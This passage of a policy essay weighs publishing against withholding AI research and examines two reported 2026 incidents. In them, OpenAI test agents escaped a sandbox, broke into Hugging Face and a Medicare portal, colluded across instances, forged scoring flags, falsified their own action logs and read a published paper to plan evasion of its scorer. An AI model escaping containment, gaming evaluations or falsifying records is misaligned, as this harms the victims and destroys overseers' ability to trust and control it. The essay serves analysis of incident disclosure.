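How much a rival gains from a publication depends on what the rival can already do. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are skilled enough to use a piece of research but could not have discovered it themselves. Who falls in this zone depends on what a laboratory releases. Original insights help strong research groups most, code helps weaker groups, and weights help people who can't afford to train a model. A laboratory that fears a well-funded foreign competitor should therefore worry mainly about releasing insights, while one that fears small criminal groups should worry more about releasing weights.

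Publication also helps people who are trying to prevent harm. To judge how much it helps, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether these defenders would have known about the danger anyway, whether an effective remedy exists and how hard it is to spread. Publishing a flaw in ordinary software is useful to defenders because the maker can often write a repair within weeks and send it to everyone. Publishing a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge is much less useful to them, because it helps a country build bombs but doesn't help its neighbour build a better shelter.

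Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse often falls between these cases. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research would do more to help misuse than to prevent it, and that this would happen more often than in computer security. Their analysis left out the other benefits of open science, so they were not recommending that research be withheld in all such cases.

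AI may now be weakening the case for openness in computer security as well. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders now have less time after publishing a fix before someone exploits the flaw it reveals.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common argument against withholding research, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. The Brown students made this argument about GPT-2. If every laboratory reasons this way, all of them publish, even when they could all have waited. They suggest researchers instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is good advice for a profession that can agree on rules, but it is less useful to a single laboratory that expects its competitors to publish whatever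 it does, as Szilard discovered with Joliot-Curie.

Their framework is mainly about deliberate misuse, but they suggest in an appendix that it could also cover accidents, including those caused by a defect in the technology itself. Other researchers might repair such a defect after the technology is published. If a new training method tends to produce models that deceive their makers, keeping it secret stops careless developers from using it, but also stops outside researchers from finding the defect while the laboratory that invented the method keeps using it.

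## Whether a shorter timeline favours secrecy or scrutiny

Premise 4 of the argument for secrecy, that withholding information does more good than harm, could be false even if AGI is near and secrecy slows rivals by some months. Secrecy also keeps information from people who would use it to make AI safer. A short timeline gives rivals less time to exploit a published idea, but it also gives safety researchers and regulators less time to act on it, and which group loses more depends on the information.

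### An illustration with three kinds of information

The numbers in this model are invented and only illustrate the reasoning. Suppose a laboratory could publish something today, and AGI will arrive in T months if it doesn't publish. Rivals need d months before they can use the information to build AGI, and s months pass before the information improves safety or oversight. If T is below d, publishing can't hasten AGI. If T is above d, rivals can use the information for T − d months before AGI arrives. Similarly, publishing can't help safety in time if T is below s, but if T is above s, people working on safety can use the information for T − s months.

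Basic theory, such as MIRI's work on aiming an AI at a chosen task, takes 36 months to help either rivals or outside safety researchers. A training method helps rivals after 3 months, but outside researchers need 12 to find its dangers and work out remedies. A report of what a model can do, and of what has gone wrong with it, helps others build AGI only indirectly, by showing them where to look. It takes 12 months to help them, but people can act on its warning within 2.

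| Information | d | s | Rivals' months of use, T = 24 | Safety months of use, T = 24 | Rivals' months of use, T = 120 | Safety months of use, T = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic theory | 36 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 84 | 84 |
| Training method | 3 | 12 | 21 | 12 | 117 | 108 |
| Report of capabilities and incidents | 12 | 2 | 12 | 22 | 108 | 118 |

If a theory takes three years to become useful and AGI is ten years away, publishing the theory now could help capabilities research for seven years. If AGI is two years away, the theory can't help that research at all, and there is no longer a reason to hide it. This is why Nate Soares wrote in 2018 that short timelines made this worry less important. But the theory can't help safety in time either, so the laboratory gains little by publishing. The laboratory also has to allow for being wrong about the date. If it gives equal odds to two years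 and ten, it should expect an average of 42 months of use for capabilities research and the same for safety, so the worry about capabilities is half as strong as it would be if AGI were certain to be ten years away.

If rivals need three months to start using a published training method and safety researchers need a year, rivals get nine more months of use before AGI, provided AGI is at least a year away. Over ten years that difference hardly matters. Over two years it gives rivals nearly twice as long as safety researchers, and if AGI were ten months away, rivals would have seven months and safety researchers none. A short timeline therefore strengthens the reason to hide methods.

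A shorter timeline strengthens the case for publishing the report. Suppose people working on safety need two months to put it to use and rivals need a year. If AGI is at least a year away, the safety researchers get ten more months of use from it than rivals do. If AGI is ten months away, they get eight months and rivals get none. Delay also takes up a larger share of the useful time when the timeline is shorter. A company that holds the report back for three months loses 3 of its 118 useful months for safety if AGI is ten years away, 3 of 22 if it is two years away, and 3 of 4 if it is six months away.

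The model counts months but doesn't assign them a value. A company might believe that a month of a rival's progress does more harm than several months of outside oversight do good. It could then, without contradiction, keep even the report secret when AGI is two years away. That reasoning fails only when AGI is less than 12 months away, because the report can then no longer help rivals.

Secrecy also tends to delay rivals rather than stop them. Suppose the delay is six months, which is within the range of measured lags behind the leading models. If AGI is two years away, rivals lose 6 of the 21 months they would otherwise have had with the training method, while outside safety researchers who have to wait just as long lose 6 of their 12. A laboratory therefore has some reason to show trusted outsiders even the methods it keeps from competitors.

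### When a report helps rivals too

The result for reports depends heavily on the assumption that reports help rivals slowly. But investors who hear about an astonishing model might give its competitors more money within weeks. If d falls from 12 months to 3, rivals can use the report for 21 months when AGI is two years away, almost as long as the 22 months in which it helps safety. When AGI is ten months away, rivals can use it for seven months instead of none. A company that worries more about rivals than about oversight would then have a reason to hide its reports until AGI is three months away.

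If Kokotajlo is right that rivals are already racing as hard as they can, a report won't spur them much and d stays at 12. The effect also depends on what the report contains. A competitor would learn very little about training from the date of a break-in, the systems affected and the safeguards that failed. A list of record-breaking test scores would be more likely to spur rivals on. But some people read even warnings of danger as advertisements, so leaving out the scores may not be enough.

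A company can also warn only the victim or a regulator. The warning then reaches the people who need to make repairs without giving competitors anything to show investors. But the public can't check what the company said or whether anyone acted on it.

The argument also depends on research continuing at its present speed. If AI makes all research three times as fast, basic theory needs only 12 months to become useful for either purpose. With AGI two years away, both sides then have 12 months to use it, so there is again a reason to hide it. Anyone who expects AGI soon because AI will automate research therefore cannot treat the theory as harmless.

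### The Hugging Face breach

Two incidents in 2026 give some evidence of how quickly a report helps. In July OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on a test called ExploitGym, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Its agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to report the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried it out and that the company did not know which model they used. By then the company had closed the attackers' entry routes and replaced the stolen credentials. It advised users to change their access tokens as a precaution.

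OpenAI later gave its account of the events in a technical report. On 17 July it wrote to Hugging Face as a customer, worried that the attack might have affected its data. On 19 July an alarm alerted it to strange activity in its own research systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

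OpenAI's own alarm started the search, and the company would probably have contacted Hugging Face about the credentials even without the public disclosure. The two companies made the connection in private by comparing their findings, so it would be too strong to say that publicity solved the case. But Hugging Face's public disclosure warned its users four days earlier than if it had waited until it knew who was responsible.

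OpenAI had missed or failed to act on earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory, the system that supplied them with software. OpenAI repaired the damage and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents found another way out within days.

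The delay also mattered for training. On 11 June, OpenAI began training a highly persistent new model that could read the messages earlier agents had left, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which was compiled from a conference talk by OpenAI. Hindustan Times adds that OpenAI's agents had cheated on a test during training without getting caught, which seems to have contributed to the later attack.

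Other employees had seen the message board in May, but the managers responsible for responding to incidents did not understand its significance in early July. The information failed to spread within a single company, so commercial secrecy doesn't explain this. A duty to report such events to an outside body might still have helped, because someone would have had to collect and explain them. This is a guess, and an outside body could also have misjudged the early signs.

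### What outside investigators added

OpenAI invited two employees of METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

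The investigators also corrected the accepted explanation of the attack. OpenAI's first statement (2026) had described models so intent on passing the test that they broke in to get the solutions. In ExploitGym, a model proves it has broken into a piece of software by retrieving a short piece of data called a flag. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the flags themselves. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. Better protection for the answers would therefore not have removed their main reason for attacking.

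Some agents had also learned to falsify the record of their own actions, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The investigators found such falsifications in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined. Companies use these records to check what their models have done, so other developers needed to know about the technique even if it had no part in the break-in. Outside scrutiny could also reassure people. The falsifications were all small experiments, and Greenblatt (2026) noted in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

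But OpenAI chose the period the investigators could study, which ended on 13 July, and could remove any non-public information. For commercial reasons, it limited them to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in or the quality of its response. They had six days on the premises and far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

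METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with AI companies. It worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators again, and said this had affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, though it stood by its conclusions. The arrangement also had advantages, since OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and supplied more transcripts after they pointed out gaps. Investigators with a legal right to the evidence would not depend on being invited back, but staff might be less forthcoming with them.

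Having several accounts made omissions easier to spot. Forlini (2026) compared them for Fortune in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* and noticed that OpenAI had not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. OpenAI's report also contained no code, while Hugging Face's later analysis did.

### The Medicare portal

The other incident is a better test of delay, because for weeks only OpenAI could have reported it. Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and publishes statistics about it through an online portal. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test hacked into the portal and read non-public files.

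Documents the government tabled in parliament on 23 November show how long each stage took. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives most of the dates.

| Period | Length | Who is known to have been aware |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI |
| 10 to 24 September | 14 days | OpenAI, then a growing number of Australian officials |

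The longest of these periods was due to late detection, not secrecy. OpenAI found the break-in only when it reviewed billions of past test and training runs, and no reporting rule can make a company disclose what it hasn't noticed. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI began this review after the Hugging Face attack, so investigating one incident uncovered another that the victim had missed. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Services Australia might never have discovered the break-in without OpenAI's email.

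OpenAI was responsible for the next 29 days of delay. In ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, it said it had been "validating and investigating the facts". At the hearing described in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon conceded that OpenAI should have told those affected much sooner, even with only partial information. If California's 15-day limit for reporting safety incidents had applied from 12 August, Australia would have heard two weeks earlier.

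OpenAI eventually emailed an inbox where members of the public report security flaws, and Services Australia's staff saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, less than six days after the report. The flaw had stayed open for 34 days after OpenAI recorded the incident, and anyone else who found it in that time could also have used it. The damage in this case was small. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records, and the material it saw included aggregate statistics and the names of internal files.

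In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI went public one day after making the connection, saying it was sharing preliminary findings to help defenders. When it found the Medicare break-in three weeks later, it spent a month checking the facts. The Hugging Face attack was far more serious, which may explain the difference. But Hugging Face had also already announced the attack, whereas nobody in Australia knew about the break-in. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they fit the suspicion that a company reports faster when somebody else may report first.

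The Australian inquiries also revealed delays within the government. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had not notified anyone until 10 September. The tabled documents show that his own office did not hear for another nine days, and that the security chief of Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The government released these documents because a senator asked for them. Without her request, the public would have known about the company's delay but much less about the government's.

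On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. One is to consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a fixed time, even when a system misbehaves without hacking anybody. OpenAI said it would welcome such a rule. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the review's findings, so outsiders can't judge whether the recommendations follow from them.

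The recommendations came exactly two months after OpenAI's email, which matches the model's assumed value of s for a report only by coincidence. Response times vary widely, since Services Australia needed days to shut down a portal, while the government does not expect to introduce its AI safety law until 2027. Anyone who expects AGI within a year should therefore rely on reports much more to help people repair and investigate things than to bring about new laws in time.

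### How far the two cases reach

Both incidents support telling victims, investigators and eventually the public when an AI system has done something dangerous, but not publishing training methods. Hugging Face could repair its systems, and METR could explain the agents' motives, without releasing anything that would let a competitor train the same model. OpenAI did reveal that the main model was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol and that it had trained the model for persistence and for working with other agents. That might give a competitor a useful hint, so an incident report can carry some risk.

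The attack on Hugging Face gives slightly more support to the case for publishing weights. When the company tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack code. Hugging Face instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face special access to its models for security work, so a developer can partly meet this need without releasing weights. Defenders who can't send sensitive data to an outside company would still need a model they can run themselves.

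Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded more broadly that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". The breach is good evidence that a company can overlook its own failures, but it doesn't show that broad openness would have prevented them. Delangue also has a commercial interest in openness, because his company's business depends on people sharing AI models. The publicity in July didn't stop further failures at OpenAI, which had to suspend work on its most capable models in September after another agent got past its barriers.

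The incidents also had victims who could notice something wrong or whom the company could warn. If a laboratory has a model close to AGI that has not yet attacked anyone, nobody outside has a broken system to investigate. The argument for disclosing that model's abilities therefore needs other grounds, such as Kokotajlo's point that outsiders may find flaws that insiders miss.

Disclosure can also help attackers, as it did during the Hugging Face incident. On 19 July OpenAI's agents found that the computer they were running on had a recently published Linux flaw. They downloaded a public program that exploited it, adapted the program and took control of the machine. OpenAI reported the flaws in Artifactory privately to the software's maker so that it could prepare a fix. Hugging Face likewise published only after it had closed the attackers' way in. Keeping a flaw secret for a few days while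 someone fixes it is compatible with prompt reporting, as long as the people who have to fix it hear at once.

Models, as well as attackers, can read what a laboratory publishes. The agents had studied the published paper about ExploitGym, which convinced them that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI hadn't used that check, but the agents planned days of cheating around it. A laboratory that publishes exactly how it monitors its models may therefore be giving those models the same information.
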